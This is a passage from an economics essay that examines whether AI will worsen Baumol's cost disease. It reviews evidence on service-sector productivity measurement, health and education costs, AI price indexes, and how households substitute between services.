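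Competition usually erodes such advantages, and the relative price of care then rises. Until then, care looks less affected by the cost disease than it is, and buyers do not get the cheap returns that were supposed to make them richer.

Prices and wages are also slow to change. Brault, Haghighi and Yang's (2026) Bank of Canada working paper, *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, models the early stage in a two-sector economy in which only one sector, with 30 percent of workers and spending, adopts AI. In the model, changing prices quickly is costly for firms, employers cannot cut wages, and at first neither workers nor capital can change sector. Households spend a fixed share of their budget on each sector, so σ is 1.

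The paper compares two kinds of AI progress, scaled to raise the sector's potential output equally. In the first, workers become 3 percent more productive. Costs fall, but because prices are sticky, they fall by less than costs do. Sales therefore don't rise enough to keep all the workers employed, and some lose their jobs. If prices were fully flexible, sales would rise just enough to preserve employment.

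In the second, capital takes over more of the tasks, and its share rises from 30 to 34 percent. Each firm expects to save money by using more machines. But the sector has a fixed number of machines, so firms bid up the cost of renting them, and wages cannot fall to compensate. Costs therefore rise, and the AI sector's price goes up by well under 1 percent. The service that AI has not touched becomes slightly cheaper in comparison, which is the opposite of Baumol's prediction.

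To restore full employment in the AI sector, the central bank would have to cut interest rates by 1.48 percentage points in the first case and 3.34 in the second. Lower rates increase spending in both sectors, but workers in the other sector are already fully employed, so the extra spending there mostly raises prices. The human service becomes relatively more expensive after all, partly because of monetary policy. If workers could move freely between sectors, the cuts would shrink to 0.44 and 1.05 points.

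Brault and colleagues chose the model's parameters to illustrate these mechanisms and did not estimate them from AI's actual effects. They also note that the perverse price rise may disappear if capital can flow into the sector or firms can invest quickly. The model is most useful as a warning about timing. In the first year or two, a sudden jump in the price of care relative to services that AI has made cheaper would be only weak evidence for Baumol's theory, and the lack of a rise would be only weak evidence against it.

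### American industries from 1948 to 2001

Over several decades, these short-run disturbances should average out. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), which Baumol cited as confirmation of his price prediction, Nordhaus compared each American industry's average productivity growth with its average price growth. If productivity grew one percentage point a year more slowly in one industry than in another, its price rose, on average, about one point a year faster.

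That slope is informative because different assumptions predict different slopes. If workers move freely between jobs and firms pass all their savings on to customers, the slope should be exactly one. If workers could not change jobs and σ were 0.5, it would be two, as in the example economy, where a tenfold productivity gain raised the relative price a hundredfold. If firms kept half of their savings, or workers in fast-improving industries took half of them in higher pay, it would be about a half. The slope would also be one if workers could not change jobs and σ were 1, so the result does not prove that workers moved. But it makes it hard to believe that firms or their employees kept most of the gains for half a century.

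Nordhaus found that productivity growth in an industry had little effect on its wages, and that customers received most of the benefit through lower prices. The output of stagnant industries fell relative to that of other industries. This is closer to Baumol's second proposition than to his third, in which the ratio of real outputs stays fixed. Outside manufacturing, industries with fast productivity growth tended to add jobs and hours more slowly.

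Part of the correlation could be an artefact. Statisticians calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index, so an index that overstates the rise in price also understates productivity growth. This error alone would produce a negative correlation between the two. The result is also difficult to apply to AI because of the speed of change. The industries in the study had decades to adjust to gaps of a few percentage points a year, whereas tax preparation in the example becomes ten times as productive at once.

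Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis on 139 industries from 1987 to 2016, with many more services. They used total factor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and other inputs combined. Prices again rose faster where productivity grew more slowly. They rose most in industries that both had little productivity growth and employed many college graduates.

### The quarrel over hospitals and schools

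Baumol's theory is most disputed in health care and education, where there are many other possible explanations for rising costs. American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Health spending per head rose almost ninefold between 1960 and 2016. Critics of both systems blame waste, regulation, monopoly, lawsuits or a shortage of doctors, while defenders say the services have improved.

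Helland and Tabarrok reject most of these explanations because they do not fit the trend. Administration stayed at about 16 percent of public colleges' spending from 1980 to 2014, and the share for buildings and maintenance fell from about 9 to 7 percent, even though some campuses now have climbing walls and artificial rivers. Malpractice payments are 0.12 percent of health spending. American medicine spends heavily on administration, but if this was a tenth of costs in 1950, it would have to be 82 percent today to explain the growth since then. Across the 139 industries, price increases had little connection with the amount of federal regulation or, once two unusual industries were left out, with the market share of the largest firms.

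They argue that better quality doesn't explain the rising cost of either service. Mathematics scores for 17-year-olds barely changed after 1978, so better schooling can't explain a doubling of spending. Medicine has clearly improved, but better knowledge need not cost more to use, and treating an infection with antibiotics may cost less than bloodletting did. Their rejection of quality as an explanation for medical costs is the weakest they make, because medicine has also added many expensive treatments, and they acknowledge a strong argument by the economist Joseph Newhouse that technology drives health costs.

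Helland and Tabarrok attribute the higher prices to the rising price of skilled labour. Spending on instruction per teacher, 90 percent of which is salary and benefits, rose 2.6-fold between 1950 and 2013, and schools hired more teachers per pupil. Doctors' real incomes tripled after 1960, while the number of doctors per person more than doubled. They add that Americans bought more schooling and health care as prices rose. If waste or regulation had simply pushed up prices, people should have bought less. That seems to have happened with subway lines, which cost two to ten times as much to build in New York and Los Angeles as in cities of other developed countries.

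This argument has a gap, because a government that subsidises a service while restricting its supply would also cause both prices and purchases to rise. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this case in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*. Government pays for much of American education and health care, while licensing keeps out cheaper providers, such as nurses who could treat patients on their own. Caplan doubts that the Baumol effect explains even half of the price increase. He also disputes the claim that a constant rule cannot cause a growing problem. For example, a rent ceiling of 500 dollars imposed in 1960, when rents were much lower, has no effect at first but causes a shortage once rents reach it.

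Tabarrok replied in Marginal Revolution's *SlateStarCodex and Caplan* (2019) that Caplan was answering a different question. Letting in more immigrants would make health care cheaper, but it would make cars cheaper too, so it can't explain why one price rose and the other fell. Cars are also heavily regulated. The economist Arnold Kling sides with Caplan on subsidies and restricted supply, but he acknowledges in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered* that health spending has risen at the same rate in most developed countries despite their different governments, which is hard to square with his view. He offers a partial explanation, which is that patients in most of those countries pay little out of their own pockets.

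The immobile-worker example shows how both sides can be right. If anyone can learn to provide a service, subsidies alone should not raise its price for long, because higher pay attracts newcomers until pay is back in line with other jobs. Subsidies have a lasting effect only when licences or scarce training places keep people out, and then workers in the service earn more than comparable workers elsewhere. American teachers do not seem to earn more in this way. Helland and Tabarrok report that teachers' unions raise pay by only about 5 percent, and that teachers earn a normal wage for their education. Doctors' incomes have grown faster than those of any other profession, so restricted supply is a more plausible part of the explanation for medicine. Cosmetic surgery provides a little evidence for Caplan, because insurers rarely cover it. Another Econlib post reports that its price rose 32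 percent while consumer prices rose 47 percent, though faster surgical techniques could also explain the difference.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander found most of Helland and Tabarrok's case convincing, but his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex raised objections that are harder to reconcile with Baumol. Excluding benefits, teachers' salaries were only 6 percent higher than in 1970 after inflation, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. An average man had to work five months to pay for a year at a private college in 1971 but fourteen months in 2016. If all pay rises together, a stagnant service should take the same number of hours of work to pay for. The increase for college must therefore have another cause, such as more staff per student, higher markups or a widening gap between professors' pay and the average man's.

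Unequal pay growth probably explains part of why some human services have become dearer faster than others. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, the real incomes of barbers and bus drivers have barely risen since 1960, while those of doctors and nurses have tripled. In practice there have been at least two wages, rather than the single one in Baumol's model, and the services that became expensive fastest were those that had to compete for graduates. If AI automates much of what graduates do in offices, it could weaken the competition that made teachers and nurses expensive. Helland and Tabarrok note that training more programmers or engineers would tend to make medical care cheaper, because all skilled workers are ultimately in the same market. Software that replaced programmers would have a similar effect on the cost of a nurse, provided that would-be programmers were able and willing to train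 as nurses instead.

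## Whether slow productivity growth in services is real

Baumol's theory and Nordhaus's test of it both rely on measures of service output. Statisticians can count cars of a given model, but it is harder to say what a hospital or a school produces. If the official figures miss most of the improvement in services, part of the cost disease is a measurement error.

### Three ways to measure a clinic

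Statisticians measure the output of most services by dividing revenue by a price index, called a deflator. For some services, they count what providers do, such as operations performed or pupils taught. Much of government sells nothing, so it has no revenue to deflate. Statisticians have traditionally valued its output at the cost of producing it, which is mostly wages.

Suppose a clinic with ten staff performs 1,000 operations a year at 1,000 dollars each, and half of them cure the patient. A year later the same staff perform 1,000 operations at 1,100 dollars each, and 600 cure the patient. Revenue and the price of an operation have both risen by 10 percent, so deflated revenue is unchanged, as is the number of operations. Both methods show no productivity growth. But a cure used to cost 2,000 dollars and now costs about 1,833, or 8 percent less. If revenue is deflated by a price index for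 cures, output has risen by 20 percent.

If a government clinic treats patients for free, its output is measured by its wage bill, adjusted for pay rises. Measured output per worker therefore cannot grow, even if the same staff perform more operations. Some countries now count treatments and pupils at public hospitals and schools instead, which fixes this problem but still misses improvements in cure rates.

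### American services after 1995

Until the mid-1990s, the American figures looked much as Baumol would have expected. *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, by Triplett and Bosworth (2003), reports that output per worker in 22 service industries grew by an average of 1 percent a year between 1977 and 1995, while total factor productivity (TFP) hardly grew at all. From 1995 to 2000, output per worker in 27 service industries grew by 2.5 percent a year, about as fast as in the whole economy, and TFP growth rose to about 1.4 percent a year, with industries weighted by size. Triplett and Bosworth concluded from this faster growth that Baumol's disease had been cured.

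The recovery was broad, with productivity growth accelerating in 15 of the 22 industries. Leaving out securities brokers, whose productivity soared, lowers the average for the later period to 1.9 percent. The recovery also lasted. *The Early 21st Century U.S. Productivity Expansion is Still in Services* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2007) found that up to 2005 productivity had accelerated more in services than in goods. According to Dani Rodrik's *The Quiet Revolution in Services* (2026), between 2000 and 2024 American labour productivity grew by 4.4 percent a year in wholesale trade, 3 percent in food service, 2.9 percent in retailing and 2.1 percent in hotels, but only 0.2 percent in manufacturing.

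These figures show that Baumol was wrong to call retailing and restaurants stagnant. They are weaker evidence against his theory, which applies to whichever activities are stagnant. Part of the gain in food service may be illusory, because a restaurant that switches from table service to takeaway sells more meals per worker but provides less service with each meal.

The recovery in services productivity is least informative about trust-intensive work. Triplett and Bosworth left out social services, which include childcare, because the figures for capital in non-profit organisations were unreliable. The recovery is more relevant to services that AI makes cheaper. In a later chapter, Triplett and Bosworth attribute 80 percent of information technology's contribution to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2001 to its use in service industries.

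### Do growing services attract less suited workers?

The economist Alwyn Young gives another reason to doubt the gap in productivity growth between goods and services. Suppose that ten tax preparers in the example economy become carers. The original fifty carers still provide one unit each, but the newcomers are less talented at the work and provide only 0.7 each. Sixty carers now provide 57 units, so output per carer has fallen by 5 percent. If the ten were also the slowest preparers, completing eight returns each when the average was ten, output per remaining preparer rises to 10.5. Measured productivity has risen in tax preparation and fallen in care only because people have moved.

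Productivity growth in services may look slower than it is because workers' average ability falls as a sector grows. Young (2014), in *Structural Transformation, the Mismeasurement of Productivity Growth, and the Cost Disease of Services*, estimates the size of this fall using changes in military spending, which move workers between industries for reasons other than productivity. A simple comparison of sectors would not isolate the effect, because productivity itself affects where people work. Young concludes that goods and services may well have similar underlying productivity growth.

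According to the 2013 working paper, productivity by conventional measures grew faster in goods than in services by 0.8 percentage points a year in the United States and by 1.4 points across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Young's estimates of the true difference range from 0.5 points faster growth in goods to 0.4 points faster growth in services. In the published article, Young acknowledges that the key estimate is imprecise.

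His argument assumes that the people who choose a job are the best at it. As Marginal Revolution's *Is the cost disease of services an illusion?* (2014) explains, the typist must be a better typist than the lawyer. If lawyers type faster but practise law because it pays better, a lawyer who becomes a typist raises typists' average speed.

Martin Shu tested Young's argument on American data in *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*. Former manufacturing workers earned less than existing workers in education, health and public services, as the argument predicts, but more than existing workers in professional services. Shu found that this sorting of workers contributes little to the cost disease overall. An earlier version of the paper, from 2021, attributes about 52 percent of the decline in labour productivity in public services between 1989 and 2019 to sorting,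 but only about 17 percent of labour productivity growth in manufacturing and business services. Large gaps between sectors remained after accounting for sorting.

Shu's evidence is more direct than Young's because it follows individual workers as they move. But it uses pay to measure ability, which is less reliable in schools and public offices, where pay often follows fixed scales. Young seems partly right about the services most likely to be trust-intensive and mostly wrong about services as a whole.

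Even if Young were entirely right, care would still become more expensive as it expanded, because the sector would have to hire less suitable carers. But the price would stop rising once the sector stopped growing, whereas in Baumol's account it rises for as long as productivity grows elsewhere. If AI pushes many office workers into care, measured productivity in care could fall for a few years even if the work itself doesn't change.

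### What medical care costs per recovery

The choice of price index matters most in medicine. Triplett and Bosworth report that output per worker in American medical care fell by 0.5 percent a year before 1995 and rose by 0.7 percent a year afterwards. They attribute the improvement to statisticians replacing the consumer price index for medical care with new producer price indexes that rose more slowly. The old and new indexes overlapped for a time, which showed that the difference came from the method and not from hospitals cutting their costs.

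Even with the new indexes, medical TFP fell by 0.4 percent a year after 1995. Taken literally, this means that doctors and hospitals were getting steadily worse at turning labour and equipment into treatment, which is hard to believe. Triplett also recalculated the output of mental health care using better price indexes, including one for treating depression. In the government data, output shrank by 1.4 percent a year between 1990 and 1995, but by his calculation it grew by 5 percent a year.

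In the first well-known case, David Cutler and colleagues found in 1998 that the price of treating a heart attack was rising, but that it was falling after they adjusted for better outcomes, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. The blog's author found a similar pattern for cancer, where the price of treatment rose while its quality-adjusted cost stayed flat or fell.

Economists usually adjust medical prices for quality by putting a value on the health gained. Suppose an old treatment costs 20,000 dollars, and a new one costs 25,000 and adds an average of a tenth of a year of life. If a year of life is worth 100,000 dollars, the gain is worth 10,000. Subtracting it from the new price gives a quality-adjusted price of 15,000, which is 25 percent lower than the old price, although the bill has risen by 25 percent. If a year of life is worth only 30,000 dollars, the gain is worth 3,000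 and the quality-adjusted price is 22,000, a rise of 10 percent.

These estimates can therefore be challenged on the value they assign to life, but some hold across a range of values. Marginal Revolution's *Are quality-adjusted medical prices declining for chronic disease?* (2019) reports a study by Karen Eggleston and colleagues of 123,548 people with type 2 diabetes in four health systems. In every system, the longer lives were worth more than the added cost of care, even if medical care caused only part of the improvement in survival.

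In a working paper, Dauda, Dunn and Hall (2020) compared several methods of measuring medical prices across many illnesses and found that the one based on patients' welfare was the most robust. Hedonic regression, the usual method for computers, estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. It assumes that buyers respond to prices, and the same economists explain in the supplement to their later article on medical prices that this suits medicine poorly because patients don't pay the full price.

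*Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dunn, Hall and Dauda, 2022) draws on more than 8,000 cost-effectiveness studies to examine medicine as a whole. It combines an ordinary medical price index with estimates of how much new treatments lowered the quality-adjusted price and how quickly those treatments spread. Official figures show American medical prices rising 0.53 percent a year faster than general inflation between 2000 and 2017, or about 9 percent over the whole period. With the adjustment, medical prices fell 1.33 percent a year relative to inflation, or about 20 percent over the period.

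If prices follow productivity as closely as Nordhaus found, this evidence would make medicine a progressive industry, but that conclusion goes too far. Measures of general inflation also miss some improvements in quality, so the comparison favours medicine. Cost-effectiveness studies may also be biased towards treatments that work, because failed treatments give researchers less to publish.

Medical care has improved mostly through drugs, devices and better knowledge of what to do, while the hours of human attention it requires have hardly changed. Washing a patient takes a nurse as long as it did in 2000. The average quality-adjusted price of medical care can therefore fall even if bedside care has a severe cost disease. Adjusting for quality also doesn't reduce anyone's bill, because a patient usually cannot get the treatment of 1990 at the price of 1990.

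### Schools and public offices

Better measurement does not help education in the same way. The American Interest's *Notes on Cost Disease* (2017) calculates that the cost of American schooling roughly doubled over forty years without a matching rise in measurable quality, which agrees with Helland and Tabarrok's evidence on test scores.

Measuring the output of government services by their cost may even overstate their productivity. If a school cuts its classes from 25 pupils to 20 by hiring more teachers, the extra teachers count as extra output, and measured productivity stays the same. Counting pupils instead shows output per teacher falling by 20 percent. Which measure is right depends on what smaller classes are for. If they are only a means to better scores, the school has become less productive. If parents value the attention itself, as Baumol supposed, the school is providing more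 of it, and scores are too narrow a measure.

Productivity can clearly change in public offices that handle standard cases, but the old convention of setting output equal to cost hides these changes. *Information Technology and Baumol's Disease*, a study of about 60 activities at the US Social Security Administration from 1985 to 2008, found higher productivity where the agency used more computing staff, though this is a correlation.

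### When a chatbot replaces a tutor

AI could widen the gap between the actual output of services and the output that official statistics record. Suppose a family pays a tutor 40 dollars an hour for 50 hours a year, then switches to a chatbot that costs 20 dollars a month. Its spending falls from 2,000 dollars a year to 240. If the child learns as much as before, the price of learning has fallen by 88 percent.

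If a family replaced 2,000 dollars of tutoring with a 240-dollar chatbot subscription, the accounts would show less tutoring and more software. Price indexes would miss the saving, because they treat an hour with a tutor and a software subscription as different products, and neither price has changed. The family would probably spend the difference on something else, so total spending might recover, but no statistic would show that learning had become cheaper. If the chatbot were free, like many of the tools in Coyle's argument, the lessons would disappear from measured output altogether.

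If many families switch from human tutors to AI, the cost disease could look worse than it is. The price index for tutoring would then cover only the lessons people still buy from humans, and those fees rise with wages. Official figures could show tutoring getting more expensive even as learning became cheaper.

Better work is also hard to measure when the fee stays the same. If AI helps a radiologist catch more cancers early, but the hospital reads the same number of scans at the same price, its revenue doesn't change. The improvement would appear only in an index based on survival, and only years later. Statistics can also overstate productivity growth. When a company replaces its telephone staff with a bad chatbot, it saves money and its measured productivity rises, even if customers spend an hour trying to cancel a contract.

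### Renting AI and owning it

The national accounts treat a firm's spending on AI differently depending on how the firm pays for it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences in *Is Software Eating the World?* Suppose a tax firm sells returns for $1 million a year and buys $200,000 of supplies and outside services. Its value added, the part of its revenue that it produces itself, is $800,000. If it buys its own servers and software to run AI, the accounts record an investment and value added stays at $800,000. If it instead pays another company $100,000 a year to use that company's AI model, the accounts treat the fee as an intermediate purchase, like stationery, and value added falls to $700,000, although the firm does the same work.

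The lower value added reduces the firm's measured TFP. A second error raises it, because the accounts leave the rented AI out of the firm's capital and so count the AI's contribution as greater efficiency. Bontadini and colleagues expect the first error to be larger while spending on AI grows quickly. The missing 100,000 dollars appears as income of the AI company, so national income is roughly right, but firms that use AI look less productive than they are, and firms that sell it look more profitable than they are.

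The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, addresses part of the problem. Under the new rules, a firm records an asset if it rents dedicated hardware on a long contract and bears the operating risk, or if it holds a software licence for a year or more. Firms mostly buy AI by paying for each use, which still counts as a current expense.

Bontadini and colleagues tried a rough correction on American data. In the official figures, the share of income going to digital capital has risen sharply, but mostly within the software industry. When they counted other industries' payments for cloud computing as a return on capital, the share in those industries also rose appreciably. They could not separate AI from ordinary cloud services, so this shows that rented computing is important but not how much of it is AI.

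Poor measurement of medical quality makes services done by people look more stagnant than they are, which exaggerates the gap in productivity growth between them and services that AI has made cheaper. Treating rented AI as an expense hides part of that gap, because it makes productivity growth in the cheaper services look slower than it is.

### How fast AI itself is getting cheaper

To adjust AI spending for price changes, statisticians need a price index, but published indexes differ because they treat quality differently. AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. Suppose a model costs 10 dollars per million tokens all year, and in June a competitor releases a model that is twice as capable at the same price. A matched-model index, which tracks each model's own price, shows no change, while an index that holds capability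 constant shows the price falling by half.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) compares matched-model and quality-adjusted prices using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 AI models. It scores each model's capability using thousands of results on public tests. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model price fell by about 7 percent a year and the quality-adjusted price by about 40 percent. An earlier version reported declines of about 10 and 52 percent, but it included August 2026, which Zhu later dropped because that month's prices came from a different source.

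The estimated 40 percent annual decline in the price index is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 to 59 percent. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the data, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones show signs that developers may have trained models on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changes the ranking of models, but it slows the estimated decline to about 29 percent a year, because the index depends on how far apart the models are and not just on their order.

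Bontadini and colleagues built a smaller index from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price per token fell by about 24 percent a year, and by about 38 percent after adjusting for capability. Their unadjusted decline is much larger than Zhu's because they compare each new leading model with earlier ones, while a matched-model index leaves out a new model until its second month. The two adjusted rates are close, but the agreement may be chance because there are so few releases and the margins of error are so wide.

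Neither index measures the price of a completed task. A newer model may use far more tokens on the same job, and Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price per task had fallen, partly because the data on tokens per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. By contrast, Zhu reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls thirteenfold each year. That estimate tracks the cheapest way to do a fixed task, whereas an official price index has to cover everything people buy, including the expensive models. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software for its consumer index with matched models and no such quality adjustment, so its figures would miss most of any fall.

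### Which predictions depend on the deflator

Errors in measuring quality cannot explain why health care takes a growing share of American spending. Nominal spending shares, the number of nurses and nurses' pay are all calculated without a price deflator, so these parts of the cost disease remain even under the most generous estimates of medical progress.

The prediction about the cost of a person's time also holds. In the example economy, an hour of care costs as much as ten tax returns whether or not carers have become kinder or more skilful, and a frail man who needs somebody in the house overnight still pays for the hours. The official price is close to correct for trust-intensive services in which the customer wants the person's time. But Baumol's first proposition needs restating for services in which the customer wants a result, such as a cure, because the price of the result may fall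 while the wage of everyone who produces it rises.

Mismeasurement would most affect Baumol's propositions about output and growth, since both depend on real quantities. In *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) find that the shift towards services was an important cause of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth, but they expect the effect to be milder in future. In another paper, Duernecker and colleagues show that welfare can grow more and more slowly in an economy like Baumol's while aggregate productivity appears to grow steadily, depending on how statisticians measure real quantities. If the data also miss improvements in medical quality, the true slowdown could be smaller than the official figures suggest.

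Mismeasured prices also distort estimates of how buyers respond to price changes. In the official figures, medical care has become relatively more expensive and has taken a larger share of spending, as it would if the elasticity of substitution, σ, were below 1. If its quality-adjusted price has really been falling, the same rise in share suggests that σ is above 1 or that demand grows faster than income. The value of σ matters for predicting the effects of AI, because when a service becomes cheaper, households spend a smaller share of their budgets on it if σ is below 1 and a larger share if σ is above 1.

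## Whether cheap AI services replace human ones in household spending

When AI makes tax returns cheap, families can spend the savings on more tax returns, more home care or both. Their choice determines how many carers the economy employs. If the elasticity of substitution between the two services, σ, is constant, a short formula shows how families divide their spending.

### The share formula

Suppose a household values care and tax returns equally, and that C units of care and R returns give it a satisfaction of

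(C^((σ−1)/σ) + R^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

for any σ except 1. One more unit of care is then worth (R/C)^(1/σ) returns to the household. If care costs less than that, the household gains by buying more care and fewer returns, and if it costs more, by doing the opposite. The household therefore settles where (R/C)^(1/σ) equals p, the price of care in returns, which means that C/R = p^(−σ). Multiplying this ratio of quantities by the ratio of prices gives the ratio of spending:

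spending on care / spending on returns = p × p^(−σ) = p^(1−σ)

When σ is 1, satisfaction depends on the product of the two quantities, and the same formula holds. If the household doesn't value the services equally, its original spending ratio multiplies the right-hand side, so the formula still gives the change in that ratio.

A 1 percent rise in the relative price of care changes spending on care relative to returns by about 1 − σ percent, because the higher price adds 1 percent and the lower quantity subtracts σ percent.

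In the example economy, p rises from 1 to 10. With σ at 0.5, the spending ratio becomes the square root of 10, about 3.16, so care accounts for 3.16/4.16, or 76 percent, of spending. Workers can change jobs freely. Each carer still provides one unit, so the units of care in the table equal the number of carers.

| | Care's share of spending | Units of care | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 50 | 50 |
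| After AI, σ = 0.5 | 76% | 76 | 240 |
| After AI, σ = 1 | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| After AI, σ = 1.5 | 24% | 24 | 760 |

At σ = 0.5, families buy more of both services, even though care has become ten times as expensive relative to returns. They want almost five times as many returns as before, but each preparer now completes ten times as many, so 24 preparers are enough and the other 26 become carers. At σ = 1.5, families want fifteen times as many returns, which is more than the original 50 preparers can complete even with the productivity gain, so 26 carers become preparers.

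The last case is implausible for these services. A household would not give up help with bathing because tax returns have become cheap, and few families have any use for fifteen times as many returns. The case would be more plausible if the service AI made cheaper were something people might enjoy instead of a carer's visit, such as a talking companion. The value of σ therefore depends on which two services are compared.

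### Goods and services, or two kinds of service

Economists usually find a low σ between goods and services. AI would mainly change the price of some services relative to others, so the relevant estimate is σ between different services. Duernecker and colleagues estimate both for the United States, using industry data from 1947 to 2019.

They rank 37 service industries by average growth in labour productivity and split them at the average for services as a whole. The 20 above it, which they call progressive, include wholesale and retail trade, airlines, broadcasting and insurance. The 17 below it, which they call stagnant, include hospitals, education, restaurants and government. Productivity grew by 2.35 percent a year in the progressive group and 0.33 percent in the stagnant one. Their demand model first divides household spending between goods and services, then divides services spending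 between the two groups, with a separate σ at each step.

The estimated σ is 0.27 between goods and services and 1.03 between the two groups of services. In the example economy, care's share of spending would rise from 50 to 84 percent with a σ of 0.27, but fall to 48 percent with a σ of 1.03.

The evidence for the second figure is the timing of price and spending changes. Stagnant services kept getting more expensive relative to progressive ones, and did so faster after about 1970, but spending on them relative to progressive services stopped growing around then. If σ had been below 1, the faster price rise should have made the stagnant share grow faster. Duernecker and colleagues conclude that σ is above 1 and that rising incomes explain the earlier growth in the stagnant share.

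This inference assumes that nothing else changed households' tastes around 1970. The estimate is also so close to 1 that fixing σ at exactly 1 fits the national data almost as well. Duernecker and colleagues prefer a value above 1 because 87,017 observations of American households' spending between 1999 and 2015 give a σ of 1.23, or 1.51 after controlling for region and date. To keep higher local demand from distorting these estimates, they use prices in other regions to isolate price changes that local households did not cause. In the example economy, the two household estimates would reduce care's share to 37 and 24 percent, respectively.

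If the two groups are substitutes, stagnant services can take over the economy only if they become productive fast enough, because slower productivity growth makes them more expensive and leads households to turn to alternatives. In a projection to 2089, the stagnant group makes up 60 percent of services, compared with 59 percent in 1947. Duernecker and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion.

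If AI makes services as a whole cheaper relative to goods, the share of spending on human services depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) both between AI and human services and between services and goods. Suppose households spend 40 percent of their budgets on services that AI makes cheaper, 40 percent on human services and 20 percent on goods, with a σ of 1 between the two kinds of services. If the price of the AI services falls to a tenth of its old level and goods keep their old price relative to wages, the average price of services falls to about a third. With a σ of 0.27 between goods and services, services then fall from 80 to 63 percent of spending, and human services from 40 to about 32 percent. Human services keep their half of the services budget, but that budget loses spending to goods. Rising incomes would offset some of this loss if richer households prefer services.

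### What finer categories show

*Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level* (Sen, 2024) uses data on 43 industries from 1947 to 2020 and separates what American households consume from what firms invest in. Sen classes trade, transport, information and finance as progressive services, and their output per hour grew by 2.69 percent a year. The other services, including health, education, property and professional services, are classed as stagnant, and their output per hour grew by 0.18 percent a year.

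The stagnant services' share of consumption rose from 37.5 to 57 percent, while the progressive services' share rose only from 26.2 to 28.7 percent. The goods share fell by 21.9 points, of which farming accounts for 9 and food manufacturing for 4. The increase in the stagnant services' share of household budgets therefore came mainly from a smaller share for food, clothing and other goods.

When something gets cheaper, the share of spending that households devote to it can fall or rise. Farm productivity grew by 5.15 percent a year, and farming's share of consumption fell from 9.7 to 0.7 percent because people can eat only so much. Productivity in finance and insurance grew by 1.77 percent a year, also faster than in services as a whole, but the sector's share rose from 2.6 to 9.7 percent. If spending on tax returns follows the pattern of food, AI will free money for care, but if it follows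 the pattern of finance, households will spend that money on the cheaper service itself. Prices alone did not cause either change, so these industries are precedents for the two outcomes but don't provide measurements of σ.

Sen's model can reproduce the shift in consumption without income effects. It treats progressive services as substitutes for a bundle of goods and stagnant services. Within that bundle, goods and stagnant services are complements (σ < 1), and the industries in the stagnant group are substitutes for one another.

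A cruder calculation from the same data, using the share formula, gives a σ of about 0.8. Households spent $1.43 on stagnant services for every dollar on progressive ones in 1947, and $1.99 in 2020. If relative prices followed productivity, stagnant services became about six times as expensive relative to progressive ones over that period. This calculation attributes the whole shift in spending to prices, whereas Duernecker and colleagues attribute part of it to income and so get a σ above 1. The reliability of estimates of σ between kinds of service therefore depends on their assumptions about income.

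### A different forecast for Europe

Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021), in *Structural Change and Productivity Growth in Europe*, divide services into nine groups and study 26 European countries, Japan and the United States, using data from as early as 1970. They project productivity growth for the ten years from 2017, assuming that productivity in each sector keeps growing at its average rate over the previous twenty years. In their projection, further shifts between sectors reduce annual productivity growth by 0.06 percentage points in the United States and 0.35 points in 14 western European countries.

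One reason for the contrast is that productivity in European services grows more slowly, at a projected 0.6 percent a year compared with 1.3 percent in America. Europe also has more industry left to lose, and within services, spending moves towards the groups with little or no productivity growth. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. The European figure averages 0.21 points instead of 0.35 across projections based on past periods of 5 to 20 years. An earlier study by Sen found that the effect was fading in Europe too, but it divided services into only two groups, which Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez think may explain the disagreement.

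Their European forecast attributes most of the growth in services to business services rather than care. Services' share of the economy in the 14 countries rises by 2.9 percentage points. Business services gain 2.7 points, health 0.6 and education 0.2, while trade and transport shrink. The forecast assumes that productivity in business services falls by 0.4 percent a year. Business services include much of the legal, accounting and office work that AI might make cheaper, so the projected cost disease in Europe comes largely from services in which AI could reverse it.

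The study's demand model also hints at the value of σ between these services and health care. Each sector has its own parameter, and the elasticity between two sectors is the product of their parameters divided by the spending-weighted average parameter. For the United States, the parameter is 0.27 for business services and 0.52 for health, and the average is about 0.45. The implied elasticity is about 0.3, which would make the two strong complements. The implied elasticity between health and education is about 1.

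But these values are fragile. The parameter for business services is 0.05 in Spain and 0.98 in Portugal, and tastes are unlikely to differ so much between neighbours. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez acknowledge that their parameters also pick up differences in regulation, taxes and institutions. Because business services had almost no productivity growth in the American data, the estimate cannot show what households do when such services suddenly become cheap.

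### Why the growth of services may slow down

The forecasts so far concern the mix of services. Another question is whether services as a whole will keep growing as a share of the economy. Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Past and Future of U.S. Structural Change*, divide American output from 1947 to 2018 into durable goods, nondurable goods, construction, intellectual property products such as software, and all other services. They keep only the trends that last longer than twenty years and build a model to identify their causes.

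Services rose from 53.3 to 68.2 percent of GDP, while nondurable goods such as food and clothing fell by 14.9 points. Differences in productivity growth, through their effects on prices and incomes, explain almost all of the shift in household consumption from nondurables to services until about 1980, and about three-quarters of it since then. Tastes also began to move towards services in the 1970s. That makes it riskier to infer σ from spending patterns before and after 1970, as Duernecker and colleagues do, although Foerster and colleagues measure tastes for services relative to nondurables, not for one kind of service relative to another.

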